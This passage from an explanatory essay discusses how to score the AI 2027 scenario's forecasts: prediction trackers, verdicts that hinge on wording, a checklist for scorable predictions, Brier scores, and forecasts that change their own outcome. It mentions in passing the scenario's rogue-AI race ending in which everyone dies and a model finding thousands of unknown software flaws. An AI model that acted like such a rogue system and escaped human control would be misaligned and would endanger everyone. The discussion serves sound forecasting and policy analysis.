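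An independent tracker run by a consultant covers 53 of the scenario's predictions. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track in April, and found that most capability predictions were late while those about security and governance were early. This difference depends partly on how the tracker classifies predictions. One of its main examples is Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of unknown software flaws. The tracker counts this under security, but it could also count as an early capability, since it shows what the model can do.

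### Verdicts that depend on wording

Several verdicts in the table would change if a scorer read the prediction differently. Even the revenue forecast, which seems the most precise, depends on how a company counts sales. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted sales through partners in full. Counted that way, OpenAI's revenue had passed $55 billion by September, while *Fortune* put it at about $50 billion two months later on a narrower count. The scenario also gives $35 billion as the company's revenue for the whole of 2026, which a growing company can match while its annualised figure is much higher.

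The writers described the start of nationalisation in China as an "information-sharing mechanism" for AI companies. A grader who counted any new duty to share information could call the prediction correct, but one who looked for the giant site would not. The verdict on defence contracts depends on which company OpenBrain stands for, since they grew much as predicted for OpenAI but collapsed for Anthropic. A reader of the authors' grading similarly asked how anyone could grade the "0–2 month lead" without knowing who was in front.

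Whether the story's prediction about model release matches events depends on how it is worded. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. But Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access and published what the model could do, while in the story only a small group knows what Agent-2 can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into the same difficulty. Its panel had forecast when a government would restrict a model's *initial public release*. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because both had already been released. Most people would probably say that a government had restricted an AI model on security grounds, and the question might have resolved at once if it had said "availability" instead of "initial public release".

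Predictions with several parts are harder to get fully right. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, predicted a backlash against datacentres that would affect the 2026 elections. Opposition became a campaign issue, but the report graded the forecast as only partly correct because it also required an effect on the results. Across 69 forecasts, the report has 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half.

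The choice of total makes an even bigger difference to the tracker's success rate. Its 27 successes are 51 percent of all 53 predictions, 61 percent of the 44 it classes as testable, and 87 percent of the 31 left after also removing 13 marked only as "emerging". All three percentages are correct, so a scorer should choose the total before looking at the results.

### How to write a prediction that someone can score

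A behavioural prediction is easier to score if the writer settles these points when publishing it:

1. **Who acts.** Name the government body or company, or give a rule for identifying it, such as "the company with the highest score on a stated index".
2. **What counts.** Describe one action, with a threshold, and split anything joined by "and" into separate predictions.
3. **The deadline.** Give a date, and a later date for judging anything that might happen in secret.
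4. **The evidence.** Say which document, count or news outlet will decide it.
5. **Near misses.** List the two or three events most likely to cause an argument, and say now whether they count.
6. **The probability.**

The prediction about Chinese centralisation could have read: "There is a 40 percent probability that, by 30 June 2026, the Chinese government will have ordered at least three of the country's five largest AI developers to pool their computing power. An official announcement or matching reports from two named news agencies will count as confirmation if available by June 2028. Voluntary partnerships don't count." This wording would be dull in a story, but it could go in an appendix.

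*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to defend a favourite verdict later.

When forecasts have probabilities attached, a scorer can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

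Suppose two writers make the same four predictions and three come true. The writer who gave each a 70 percent chance has an average squared error, or Brier score, of 0.19, while the one who gave each 95 percent scores 0.23. Lower is better, so the overconfident writer does worse. *AI 2027* doesn't give probabilities for most of its behavioural predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. If its writers thought each one had a 70 percent chance, they should have expected about three in ten to be wrong.

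### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's reactions help make it come true, and self-defeating if their reactions help prevent it.

Officials know about *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox say Vice President JD Vance has read it. Vance mentioned it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*. Kokotajlo testified before the Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. This is good evidence that officials have noticed the scenario but weak evidence that it has influenced them, since Vance could have held the same view of China without reading it.

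Some critics think that stories about a race encourage one. The earlier payoff table shows how that could happen. Suppose both governments see a 40 percent chance of losing control of AI, and the United States is unsure whether China will race. Under the table's scores, the United States does better by holding back if the chance that China races is below about 69 percent. An official who raised that estimate from 60 to 75 percent after reading a convincing story about Chinese spies would switch from favoring restraint to favoring a race. China could see the change and start racing too, which would make the story look accurate.

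One reply is that the competition began long before the scenario, and a forecast that left it out would be less accurate and less useful to anyone trying to stop the race. The scenario's race ending also gives both countries a reason to hold back, because everybody dies in it. If it persuaded officials that the danger was greater than they had thought, it would make restraint more attractive in the same table. But an official who believed in the Chinese threat and dismissed the rogue AI as science fiction would have a stronger reason to race than before. Writers can't control which parts readers believe, but they can describe the dangers of racing as concretely as they describe the rival, and show what a government could do instead.

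News coverage also distorts forecasts. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* called the scenario a "doom timeline" and reported that its authors had delayed it. Their median forecasts had always been later than 2027, as Kokotajlo said in the same article. Officials who see only a headline may conclude that the danger has passed, or that the forecasters are incompetent.

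When a forecast is self-defeating, the forecaster has to decide which number to publish. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 50 percent if nobody publishes a warning, and governments reduce the real risk by 4 percentage points for every 10 points of announced risk. Announcing 50 percent will bring the real risk down to 30 percent, so the forecast will be too high. Announcing about 36 percent will bring the real risk down to about 36 percent, so it is the only forecast that stays accurate after governments respond. But announcing 50 percent leaves the world safer, so a forecaster who cares about both accuracy and safety has to choose between them or publish two numbers, one for a world that ignores the warning and one for a world that acts on it.

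The November 2026 forecast gives the first of those numbers. The forecasters assumed that nobody would substantially slow down, so they won't have been wrong if governments read the forecast, stop the most advanced AI research in the spring of 2027, and no superhuman AI researcher arrives that year. But people could disagree about what counts as a substantial slowdown. OpenAI temporarily stopped training some of its systems in 2026, and a forecaster who missed the date could blame a similar pause. The team could prevent this by defining a substantial slowdown now, for example as a cut of at least a quarter in the computing power that the leading company uses for research, lasting six months or more.
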